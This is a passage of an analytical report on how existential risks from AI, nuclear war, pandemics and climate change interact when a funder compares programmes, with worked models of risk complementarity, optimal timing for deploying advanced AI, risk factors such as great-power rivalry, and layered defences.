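| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| Certain | 0.5% |

A funder who shares Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils should therefore give lasting changes in nuclear risk significant weight when valuing AI work. One who accepts the reply to him can mostly ignore those changes, but only if the risk stays very low once the perils have passed. If it falls for a few centuries and then rises again whenever somebody invents a new weapon, the future is much shorter and the rows near the top of the table are a better guide.

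### Does a lower risk make a proportional cut more valuable?

Halving a low risk removes less danger than halving a high one, but it may protect a longer future. Whether it matters more depends on which centuries the risk estimate and the reduction apply to. Each entry in this table is the value, in centuries, of reducing a risk by a tenth.

| What the cut applies to | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 2% |
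|---|---|---|
| This century's risk, when every century has the same risk | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The same, with the value of centuries growing in a straight line | 0.5 | 5 |
| The risk in every century | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| A risk run once, before a safe future worth 1,000 centuries | 20 | 2 |

In the first row, the two effects cancel exactly, so Thorstad concludes that pessimism about risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it. In the next two rows, pessimism weakens the case, because high risk makes the reduction less valuable.

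The last row supports the ordinary view that larger risks deserve more attention, and it describes AI best if AI is a transition risk. If someone discovers that safe AI is easier to build than people feared, this century's risk falls, but the discovery gives little reason to think the year 2500 will be safer. A proportional reduction in AI risk is then worth less. By contrast, if nuclear arsenals turn out to be safer than people thought, and they will be around permanently, later centuries are safer too.

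None of this affects the foundation's choice between its two programmes if both reduce only this century's risk. The choice changes if one programme has lasting effects, such as a treaty that keeps laboratories safe for centuries, because the value of those effects depends on how long the danger lasts.

### Worlds that only just survive

Trammell points out in *Which World Gets Saved* that how good the saved future is may depend on which catastrophe was prevented. This report has so far assumed that it doesn't. Work against nuclear war prevents extinction only in worlds where a nuclear war would otherwise have happened. Those worlds are probably more violent than average, and they may have worse futures. An asteroid, however, is no more likely to hit a violent world than a peaceful one.

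In an invented example, humans are equally likely to be capable of lasting peace or bound to keep fighting. A peaceful future is worth 100 and a violent one 20. The risk of an existential nuclear war is 0.02 per cent in the peaceful case and 0.18 per cent in the violent case, which averages to Ord's estimate of 0.1 per cent. An asteroid strike is equally likely in both cases, so preventing one saves a future worth 60 on average. But nine out of ten nuclear wars would happen in the violent case, so preventing one saves a future worth only 28 on average, less than half as much.

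Each programme here protects a future with its own value, which could change how a funder ranks two programmes. If the future had the same value under both, that value would cancel out of the comparison.

It also matters why nuclear risk fell. If a treaty halves it, human nature stays the same, and preventing other catastrophes becomes only about 0.02 per cent more valuable. That is half the effect in the one-century model, because the extra worlds that avoid nuclear war have worse futures than average. If instead the estimate halves because psychologists find that people are more peaceful than they seemed, the chance of the peaceful case must have risen from 50 per cent to about 81 per cent for the risk to average 0.05 per cent. The average future is then worth 85 instead of 60, and preventing an asteroid impact becomes 42 per cent more valuable. Ord's two kinds of good news, that the danger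 has fallen or that it was always lower than people thought, can therefore have very different effects on the value of other work.

Trammell also considers the possibility that a violent future is worse than no future. If it were worth −20 in the example, the worlds saved from nuclear war would be worth −8 on average. Preventing nuclear war would then do harm, and a fall in nuclear risk would slightly lower the value of preventing other catastrophes. He doesn't claim this is true, and uses the nuclear case only to illustrate the general point.

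Commenters on the post gave several reasons to expect a smaller effect in practice. Some nuclear wars would start by accident, and these would be weaker evidence about human nature. Behaviour also depends heavily on culture and circumstances, so a species that nearly destroyed itself in one century might be peaceful a few centuries later. The violent future might also be only slightly worse. If it were worth 90 in the example, the average future would be worth 95 and the one saved from nuclear war 91, a difference of only 4 per cent. The best of these reasons seems to me to be that behaviour can change, since these futures may last for thousands of centuries.

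The argument also applies to biosecurity. A programme against bioterrorism prevents extinction only if somebody would otherwise have tried to kill everyone and could have succeeded. One commenter suggested that in such a world it might be better to work on methods that stop malicious people whatever technology they use than on methods specific to today's biology.

### Futures between good and worthless

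If AI systems, or the people who control them, determine what the long future is like, the value of surviving a pandemic depends on how well the arrival of advanced AI goes. Avoiding an AI catastrophe is only part of this. Forethought argues that the values and institutions locked in during this century could make some futures in which humanity survives much better than others.

Forethought's target is a rule of thumb by the philosopher Nick Bostrom called Maxipok, which tells people to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Let *P* be that chance and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. If an action changes them from $P_b$ and $K_b$ to $P_x$ and $K_x$, expected value rises by

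$$(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. In Forethought's example, a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would make every later period 5 per cent worse by entrenching authoritarian control. The first term is then a gain of 1 per cent of the future's value, and the second is a loss of 5 per cent. Under maxipok, the government would still be the right choice, but it would increase the future's expected value only if the risk it removed were more than 5 per cent.

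A biosecurity programme that only prevents extinction works through the first term, so its value is proportional to *K*. If better decisions about AI made the surviving future 5 per cent more valuable, the value of biosecurity and nuclear work would also rise by 5 per cent. Halving a 10 per cent risk of AI catastrophe would raise their value by about the same amount.

Maxipok would still be sound if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and nobody could move them to any other value. Forethought calls this view *Dichotomy* and examines three arguments for it. One is that any reasonably good society will eventually discover what is best and do it. Forethought replies that a lasting dictator might learn what is good and not care. Another argument is that value has an upper limit which most surviving civilisations would approach. But bad futures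 could still differ greatly in value, because there is no obvious limit to how bad a future can be.

The third argument is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, so all other futures would be nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is undecided about this premise, but replies that different groups might divide up the resources of space, and only some of them might use their share in the best way. The future's value could then be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly the maximum, depending on the size of those groups' share. I find this the most convincing of Forethought's replies because it works even if we accept the premise. But it requires the division to last, and if later generations can easily undo it, *K* will be much harder to influence now.

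A last invented example combines the two kinds of uncertainty about quality. Suppose advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a 45 per cent chance of leading to a poor future worth 20, and a 45 per cent chance of leading to a good one worth 100. The table shows how three changes would affect the value of preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction.

| Change in AI outcomes | Gain in the value of biosecurity |
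|---|---|
| Catastrophe falls to 5%, and the saved cases are equally often poor and good | 5.6% |
| Catastrophe falls to 5%, and all the saved cases are poor | 1.9% |
| Catastrophe stays at 10%, and 10 percentage points move from poor to good | 15% |

The second row applies Trammell's argument to AI. A world that only just avoids an AI catastrophe may have systems that people barely control, or that pursue roughly but not exactly what people want. One commenter on his post thought that taking the argument seriously would shift attention from nuclear war towards AI, and within AI away from methods that might produce such "almost aligned" systems. To value its programme, a biosecurity funder therefore needs both an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe and some view of how good the futures without one would be. In this example, the quality of those futures matters more than the chance of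 catastrophe.

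## Which risk comes first

The value of climate, nuclear and biological work also depends on when advanced AI arrives. When risks are independent, their order doesn't affect the chance of surviving them all. But one event might remove later risks, and AI is the main candidate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons.

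If a climate catastrophe would come after AI arrives, preventing it makes a difference only if AI has neither destroyed the future nor removed the climate danger. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and, if it doesn't, a 50 per cent chance of ending the climate danger. Then in 100 possible futures, AI causes an existential catastrophe in 10 and ends the climate danger in 45, so the climate work matters in the remaining 45.

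Work on either danger is wasted in the 10 cases where AI goes badly, so preventing a nuclear war before AI arrives matters in 90. Preventing an equally likely danger after AI arrives matters in only 45, because AI solves the problem in another 45. The later danger therefore counts half as much, entirely because AI might be a remedy.

### AI timelines and the weight of slower risks

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary by decades. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites two expert surveys whose median dates for human-level AI were 2040 and 2066. Some people now expect it much sooner. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines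 go wrong*, Ord puts transformative AI about a decade away but argues for "broad timelines", which spread the probability over many years.

The table shows how much of a century's nuclear and climate risk would still matter for different arrival dates, if nuclear risk is the same every year and all climate risk comes in the second half of the century. It leaves out the chance of an AI catastrophe, which would lower every entry by the same proportion.

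| AI arrives in | Nuclear risk, if AI surely ends it | Nuclear risk, if AI has an even chance of ending it | Climate risk, if AI surely ends it | Climate risk, if AI has an even chance of ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 55% | 0% | 50% |
| 40 years | 40% | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| 80 years | 80% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

Short AI timelines reduce the value of climate work more than that of nuclear work, because the danger from climate change comes later. But for someone who gives AI only an even chance of remedying these risks, both kinds of work keep about half their value even if AI is only ten years away. The chance that AI will be a remedy matters as much as when it arrives, and there is much less evidence for estimating that chance.

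For a steady risk such as nuclear war, AI's average arrival date matters more than the median. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 4, 10 or 40 years, the median is 10 years but the average is 18, so on average 18 per cent of the century's nuclear risk comes before AI. Short timelines also favour nuclear work that takes effect quickly. If AI arrives in ten years and ends the danger of nuclear war, a disarmament plan that takes 20 years will not help, but a better hotline next year might.

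A superintelligence might be able to reverse global warming that people today could not. The point of no return for warming would then come later, and the case for climate work as protection against existential risk would depend even more on how AI development turns out. The ordinary harms of the next decade, such as heat deaths and failed harvests, would matter as much as before.

### When delay pays

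If AI can end the other risks, people may want it soon. If more time would make it safer, they may want to wait. Let *h* be the existential risk per year from everything except AI, and let *r(d)* be the risk from AI if it arrives after a delay of *d* years. The chance of surviving both the wait and AI's arrival is

$$S(d)=(1-h)^d\,(1-r(d))$$

One more year of delay multiplies the first factor by 1 − *h*, which is a loss of *h* as a proportion. It raises the second factor by the proportion $-r'(d)/(1-r(d))$, where $-r'(d)$ is the amount by which AI risk falls in a year. Delay therefore pays as long as

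$$\frac{-r'(d)}{1-r(d)}>h$$

where the right-hand side is strictly $-\ln(1-h)$, which is almost the same as *h* when *h* is small.

Suppose AI risk is 10 per cent and falls by 0.2 percentage points a year. The left-hand side is then 0.002/0.9, or about 0.22 per cent. If the other risks total 0.1 per cent a year, waiting a year raises the chance of survival from 90 per cent to 90.11 per cent. If they total 0.3 per cent a year, waiting lowers it to 89.93 per cent. Waiting ten years raises the chance of survival by 1.1 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 0.7 in the second.

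Reducing other risks can therefore make delaying AI worthwhile when it otherwise would not be, but only if the risks reduced are large enough. Ord's estimates for the risks other than AI come to roughly 0.09 per cent a year if they are steady. With an AI risk of 10 per cent, delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points a year. Engineered pandemics make up more than a third of the 0.09 per cent. Nuclear war contributes only 0.001 percentage points, so halving it hardly affects how long humanity should wait.

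Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derives this condition and considers AI risk that falls by a constant percentage *k* each year. The best moment to deploy is then when AI risk has fallen to about

$$r^*=\frac{h}{h+k}$$

If *k* is 10 per cent and *h* is 0.1 per cent, humanity should wait to deploy AI until AI risk is about 1 per cent. If *h* never falls below some positive level, humanity should always deploy AI eventually, because waiting for ever makes extinction certain.

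The next table uses slower progress, with AI risk starting at 10 per cent and falling each year by 2 per cent of its previous level. The last column gives the value of a research programme that raises this rate of decline to 2.2 per cent.

| Other risk per year | Best delay | AI risk at arrival | Overall survival | Gain from faster safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | none | 10% | 90.0% | none |
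| 0.2% | 5 years | 9.1% | 90.0% | 0.11 points |
| 0.1% | 37 years | 4.8% | 91.8% | 0.33 points |
| 0.05% | 71 years | 2.4% | 94.2% | 0.31 points |
| 0.01% | 150 years | 0.5% | 98.0% | 0.14 points |

When the other risks are high, nobody should wait, so research that takes years to pay off is useless. As those risks fall to 0.1 per cent, that research becomes valuable, so reducing them and reducing AI risk are complements. Below 0.1 per cent, further reductions make the research less valuable, because a very long wait removes most of the AI risk even if research is slow.

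All this assumes that humanity can choose how long to delay. If politics fixes the delay at ten years, halving the other risks from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent makes faster safety progress only 0.5 per cent more valuable. The effect is large only if people respond to the lower risks by waiting longer.

Governments may also use a different *h*. Binder points out that a government cares about its own survival, which a nuclear war could end without causing human extinction. If it puts this danger at 1 per cent a year, and *k* is 10 per cent, it will deploy AI at a risk of about 9 per cent, although humanity should wait until the risk falls to 1 per cent. A new safety technique that lowers AI risk from 12 to 8 per cent could then do harm, because the government would deploy at once instead of waiting for safer AI.

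Better relations between nuclear powers would help here much more than their effect on extinction risk suggests. If they halved the danger the government faces to 0.5 per cent, the AI risk it would accept would fall from about 9 per cent to 5. This is the most promising way I can see for a reduction in nuclear risk to matter to an AI safety funder, although it depends on governments weighing risks this way.

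### Changing the order of technologies

The distinction between state and transition risks goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risks "step risks". *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* applies it to delaying AI. The paper puts the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 at 50 per cent, with a guess that each further year of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) would remove about one percentage point. Natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other state risks add about 0.003 per cent a year. If those were the only other dangers, people could delay AI for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

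Under the paper's condition, people should delay as long as AI risk falls by more in a year than the other risks add. This is slightly too strict because it doesn't divide the fall in AI risk by 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving AI. The division is needed because a catastrophe during the wait destroys a future that might have been lost to AI anyway. When AI risk is 50 per cent, a fall of one point in a year raises the chance of surviving AI from 50 to 51 per cent, a relative gain of 2 per cent. Delay is therefore worthwhile until the other risks reach about 2 per cent a year, rather than the 1 per cent implied by the paper's condition. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, still gives about a 50 per cent chance that superhuman AI kills everyone, so this correction matters to people who share his view.

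Other transition risks make a stronger case for speed. The paper combines Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen dangers from technology into a risk of about 8 per cent this century. Humanity faces only the AI risk if AI comes first and ends these dangers, but has to survive them as well as the AI risk if AI comes last.

If AI risk is 10 per cent, developing AI first gives a 90 per cent chance of survival. Developing it after the other technologies gives the same chance only if the delay cuts AI risk to about 2 per cent. If AI risk starts at 50 per cent, the delay has to cut it only to about 46 per cent. Someone who is very worried about AI, but not someone who is mildly worried, should therefore accept a good deal of danger from biotechnology in exchange for modest progress on AI safety.

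Rushing AI so that it comes first would also leave less time for safety research. Bostrom's proposal of *differential technological development* is meant to avoid this by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If governments could slow the riskiest biotechnology, AI could still come first without coming sooner. In the delay condition, this lowers *h* during the wait. It would take a great deal of international coordination, as the paper acknowledges.

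### Waiting when people are dying anyway

Bostrom's 2026 paper supports much less delay in developing superintelligence because it counts the interests of people alive today, who face ordinary death as well as existential risk. They have an average of 40 years left to live, so their annual risk of death is about 2.5 per cent, more than 25 times the figure from Ord's estimates. If superintelligence brought medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Someone choosing between superintelligence now and never would then live longer on average by choosing it now, provided the AI risk was below 97 per cent.

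Waiting can still be worthwhile, but on these figures an AI risk of 10 per cent has to fall by about 2.2 points a year to justify it. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually at most a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. An early launch is favoured when progress is very fast, because AI soon becomes safe, or very slow, because waiting does little to reduce the risk.

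He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach that stage quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If researchers can test the system during that time, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

One of his examples shows how lower background risk changes the choice. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Doubling ordinary mortality would modestly shorten the best pause.

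Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. The paper's argument is narrower than that, because Bostrom sets aside future generations, and a forum version says that the best timing overall depends on factors it doesn't cover. If someone gives future generations great weight, ordinary deaths hardly affect the answer and *h* goes back to a fraction of a per cent. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that very long delays could be best in that case.

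### The cost of waiting in the 2026 debate

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. Like Bostrom, he thinks *r* falls faster when researchers have more capable systems to study.

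The drawbacks he names include lost cures (he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years) and the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian governments. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also mention the loss of cures and of cheap robotic labour. They discuss a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan want the United States to prepare such tools now so that it can slow down later if the danger proves serious.

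A two-year delay would add little risk from other existential threats. If those threats total 0.09 per cent a year, lowering an AI risk of 10 per cent by 0.16 percentage points would offset the added risk. Anyone who expects those two years to reduce AI risk greatly can therefore mostly ignore nuclear war and pandemics when deciding whether to delay.

Much of the disagreement is about how much time safety needs and whether anybody can get it. In November, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Since America's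 lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

The measures under discussion would cause much shorter delays. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. According to Lifland's modelling, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day period that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it continued throughout. These are medians of very uncertain estimates, but delays this short add negligible nuclear and biological risk.

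Longer delays require government action. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's plan requires that China not overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If a country that slows down loses its lead to a less careful one, *r* may rise with delay instead of falling.

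A pause might also never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment drives much of today's progress, that a pause would probably scare investors away, and that restarting would be hard. In the earlier example, with other risks at 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay raised survival by 1.1 percentage points. A 1.2 per cent chance of the pause becoming permanent would cancel this gain if never building superintelligence were as bad as extinction. That assumption is very strong, because a civilisation without superintelligence could still last a long time and might try again.

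### Does time make AI safer, and does safe AI end the other risks?

Delay lowers AI risk only if safety improves faster than the situation gets worse. During a pause, computer chips may keep getting cheaper and more powerful. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that this *hardware overhang* would let more groups build a superintelligence, including some with no safety team, and intensify races between them. Slowing hardware progress as well would reduce the problem.

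*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses to do safety research and then resumes the same path it would have followed without the pause. Let *A* be the total risk still ahead, *w* the risk per month during the pause, and *m* the fraction by which a month's research lowers later risks. One more month is worthwhile when *mA* exceeds *w*. Because research also makes the pause itself safer, a pause of δ months adds as much risk as $(1-e^{-m\delta})/m$ months at the initial monthly risk. If *m* is 5 per cent, a 12-month pause adds as much risk as about nine months at that initial level. But if the lab's computing power grows while it waits, it won't resume the same path, and the calculation no longer holds.

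The assumption that safe AI ends all other risks may overstate the harm of delay. If AI would remove only half of *h*, humanity would face the other half whether AI came early or late, so a year of waiting adds only half of *h* to the total risk. In the example with *h* at 0.3 per cent, the added risk falls to 0.15 per cent a year, below the 0.22 per cent gain from waiting, so waiting becomes worthwhile. Weaker AI systems might also lower *h* during the wait for superintelligence by helping with vaccines or early warning.

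The other risks may instead rise as AI spreads. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's piece, the economics writer Noah Smith says there is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing superviruses, whether people or AI systems release them. Bostrom also thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates than lower them. If such systems raised *h* from 0.09 to 0.3 per cent a year, delay would no longer be worthwhile in the main example.

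The value of a pause depends partly on whether it would stop those tools from spreading. If they are already available, waiting prolongs the danger, and a more advanced AI might be the best defence. If the pause comes before companies release them, it keeps *h* low. A funder who favours an early pause for this reason has to weigh that benefit against Amodei's point about 2023, that safety researchers learn little from systems still too weak to be dangerous.

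## Shared causes and shared defences

Independence is probably the least realistic premise behind the survival product. A thaw between nuclear powers might also slow an AI race, and a grain reserve might feed the survivors of a pandemic as well as those of a nuclear war. The effects of such links can easily outweigh the complementarity of independent risks, and often run the other way, so that reducing one risk lowers the value of reducing another. On Ord's figures, halving nuclear risk makes AI safety work 0.05 per cent more valuable if the two risks are independent. But if a tenth of AI risk comes from tension between great powers, halving that tension makes some kinds of AI safety work 5 per cent less valuable.

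In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a former research fellow objects that the field mostly studies the risks separately. The fellowship sorted people into groups for AI, climate change, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and everything else.

### Risk factors

Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues a rough estimate of how much a condition such as great-power rivalry matters. He guesses that ruling out war between great powers for the next century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is 1 in 60, about 17 times the risk he assigns to nuclear war as a direct cause.

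The benefits of eliminating several risks don't simply add up. If warming raises existential risk partly by causing wars, preventing climate change does less good once war has been eliminated.

Ord guesses that climate change, measured this way, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to existential risk. He is thinking mainly of the strain on governments, which are willing to make only so many sacrifices for the rest of the world. The sacrifices they make over warming may leave them less willing to cooperate on AI or pandemics.

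Ord is more doubtful about double catastrophes, in which extreme warming and a pandemic together cause an existential catastrophe that neither would cause alone. Two independent events with a 1 in 100 chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of coinciding. Suppose extreme warming has a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would multiply the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic by ten. Ord puts that pandemic risk at about 1 in 10,000, so the warming would add less than 1 in 20,000. But he thinks ordinary warming might raise the largest risks by about a tenth. If it raised the risks from both AI and engineered pandemics by that much, it would account for about 1.2 percentage points of risk, over 250 times as much as in the natural pandemic example.

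All these numbers are rough guesses, as Ord says. The example in which climate tensions set off an AI race comes from *Combination existential risks* (Brennan 2019), which gives no data for it. Ord finds it plausible that a hotter world would have more endemic disease and perhaps more pandemics, but he doubts that this adds much existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think we should ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable societies are and how they would respond, rather than whether it could kill everyone. Ord's button addresses nearly the same question. The remaining disagreement is that Cremer and Kemp deny that anybody understands the world well enough to separate risks from risk factors.

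Ord also worries that people could apply the idea of a risk factor too broadly, since almost any good cause lowers existential risk a little. Someone who always wanted to work on education could now call it existential risk reduction, even though many people already work on education.

### Rivalry, AI and pandemics

The link between great-power rivalry and AI is better supported. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would weaken safety practices and regulation. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. President Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this has a reason to reject safety rules that would slow its AI development.

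These statements show that rivalry affects how American leaders think about AI, but they don't show how much risk a nuclear crisis would add. Rivalry can also exist without a full race. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

AI could raise nuclear risk. If automated weapons leave less time to decide, governments may let AI systems control a nuclear launch. Several countries have given assurances that people will stay in control, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two rivals might both believe they would win a war. Either might also fear that the other's AI could soon find its submarines or stop its missiles.

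The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. Even if he is right, fear of them could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis. But AI might also reduce the danger by helping to monitor arms control or by correcting leaders' misjudgements. The evidence for a harmful effect is limited to plausible mechanisms and a few precedents, so the size of the effect is unknown.

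An arms race could also make a nuclear war more likely to be an existential catastrophe. In 2024 Ord noted that New START, the main treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, would expire in two years and could not be renewed again, and he expected arsenals to grow. He had rated nuclear risk so low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with the existing arsenals to human extinction. That reason would be weaker if arsenals were much larger.

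The main argument that AI raises the risk from pandemics is that it could let more people make a catastrophic pathogen. Very few people want to release one, but if ten times as many people can make one, the chance that one of them will want to release it is roughly ten times as high. *Systemic cascading and compound risks*, from ALLFED, an organisation that plans for feeding people after global disasters, also lists lower barriers to making bioweapons among the dangers of rapid AI progress. There is good evidence that AI speeds up biological research. Biologists had determined about 50,000 protein structures when Ord wrote his book, and the AI system AlphaFold later supplied 200 million. But this doesn't show how many attackers AI would help or how often they would succeed.

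Finally, one catastrophe can leave survivors more vulnerable to the next. Brennan imagines a nuclear war that kills everyone outside New Zealand, followed by a pandemic and natural disasters that leave too few people to recover. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives a real example on a much smaller scale. A terrorist attack at one airport caused flights to divert to another, where congestion prevented the usual separation of taxiing planes from those taking off. Two planes then collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

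Ord's doubts about double catastrophes apply less strongly here, because the probabilities are larger. Superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity this century. Suppose such a war would raise the existential risk from engineered pandemics from 3.3 to 10 per cent by destroying hospitals and vaccine factories. That adds 0.27 percentage points to pandemic risk, more than twice Ord's estimate of the direct existential risk from nuclear war. Halving the chance of war would then make a programme that removes a fixed share of pandemic risk nearly 4 per cent less valuable.

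The tripling is an invented figure, and survivors might do better than it implies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that institutions can sometimes contain a disruption, so explaining how harm spreads doesn't yet explain how it becomes permanent. Anyone who claims that a war would lead to extinction also has to explain why the survivors couldn't rebuild.

### When a calmer world makes AI work less valuable

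Let *q* be the chance of a great-power crisis, and suppose that the existential risk from AI is

$$r_{AI}=a+bq$$

Here *a* is the AI risk if there is no chance of a crisis, and *b* is how much a crisis would add if it were certain to happen. Some AI work might remove a fixed share *s* of the risk, such as a training method that makes every company's systems somewhat safer, whatever governments are doing. Leaving out the small effect of other risks, this work is worth *s*(*a* + *bq*). Reducing *q*, the chance of a crisis, leaves less AI risk to remove and makes the work less valuable, so peace and this kind of AI work are substitutes.

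Other work succeeds only if there is no crisis. Suppose the United States and China agree to inspect each other's AI laboratories, and a crisis would end the inspections. If they would otherwise remove a fixed share of AI risk, their value is proportional to

$$(1-q)(a+bq)$$

A lower *q* makes the inspections more likely to survive, but it also leaves them less risk to remove. The slope of this expression is *b* − *a* − 2*bq*, so a small fall in *q* raises the value of the work only if

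$$a+2bq>b$$

Both examples below start with a 20 per cent chance of a crisis and an AI risk of 10 per cent. The chance of a crisis then falls to 10 per cent.

| | *a* = 0.08, *b* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.02, *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk afterwards | 9% | 6% |
| Value of work that removes a fixed share of AI risk | −10% | −40% |
| Value of work that succeeds only without a crisis | +1.25% | −32.5% |

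In the left-hand column, most AI risk is unrelated to the crisis, so the inspections become slightly more valuable because they are more likely to survive. At 10 per cent the two effects balance, and a further fall in *q* would make the inspections less valuable. In the right-hand column, the possibility of a crisis causes most of the AI risk, and the inspections lose about a third of their value because the calmer world has already removed much of the risk they were meant to reduce.

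This version of the model assumes that the chance of a crisis raises AI risk even if no crisis follows, because governments race out of fear. If only an actual crisis adds to AI risk, the inspections remove none of the added risk, because they have ended by the time it appears. Their value is then proportional to (1 − *q*)*a*, which rises by 12.5 per cent in both examples. A funder therefore cannot tell whether the effect is positive or negative without knowing whether governments start racing when they fear a crisis or only when one happens.

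If great-power tension accounts for a tenth of AI risk, as Ord's guess about total risk might suggest, halving the tension lowers AI risk from 10 to 9.5 per cent. Work that removes a fixed share of AI risk then loses 5 per cent of its value, as stated at the start. This result doesn't depend on the separate values of *b* and *q*.

The loss is still good news for humanity's survival. In the two examples, AI risk is one and four percentage points lower in the calmer world, which is 10 and 40 times Ord's estimate of the direct existential risk from nuclear war. A funder who cares about AI risk might therefore find diplomacy a good way to reduce it, if diplomacy is tractable.

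When the risks are independent, nuclear risk cancels out of the comparison between AI safety and biosecurity, but these links prevent that. AI safety work that removes a fixed share of AI risk becomes 10 or 40 per cent less valuable in a calmer world, while preventing pandemics becomes 1 or 4 per cent more valuable because humanity is more likely to survive AI. That would give the foundation a reason to move money towards biosecurity, unless the calmer world also lowered pandemic risk.

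### Defences that must all fail

Independent existential risks are complements because any one of them is enough to destroy the future. But when a disaster requires two things to go wrong, preventing one makes preventing the other less valuable. In one of Brennan's examples, a moderately superhuman AI orders a deadly virus from a laboratory whose staff fail to recognise it. Either a safer AI or a more careful laboratory would prevent the disaster, so achieving one reduces the value of achieving the other.

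Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the three defence layers against extinction: prevention, response and resilience. Let *c* be the chance that prevention fails, *g* the chance that response then fails, and *e* the chance that resilience fails after that. The chance of extinction is

$$p=c\,g\,e$$

Suppose *c* is 20 per cent, *g* is 50 per cent and *e* is 10 per cent, so that *p* is 1 per cent. Cutting *e* from 10 to 5 per cent removes half a percentage point of extinction risk. If better prevention has already halved *c*, the same improvement in resilience removes only a quarter of a point. In absolute terms the layers are substitutes with a cross-elasticity of 1, so when *c* falls by 1 per cent, work on resilience becomes 1 per cent less valuable.

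Halving *e* always halves the remaining risk, so its proportional effect doesn't change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise choosing the layer whose failure probability a given budget can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, they would work on prevention and resilience rather than response, because an impact that causes a catastrophe would almost certainly cause a global one. That advice doesn't depend on the size of the total risk. But a funder choosing between asteroids and AI needs the absolute numbers, because when prevention is already excellent, the other layers have little risk left to remove.

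Better prevention can also change which catastrophes remain. Suppose half the catastrophes in the example are accidents and half are deliberate attacks. Resilience has a 2 per cent chance of failing after an accident and an 18 per cent chance after an attack. If prevention stops all the accidents but none of the attacks, *c* halves but *e* rises to 18 per cent. The total risk falls only from 1 to 0.9 per cent, and halving *e* is worth only a tenth less than before.

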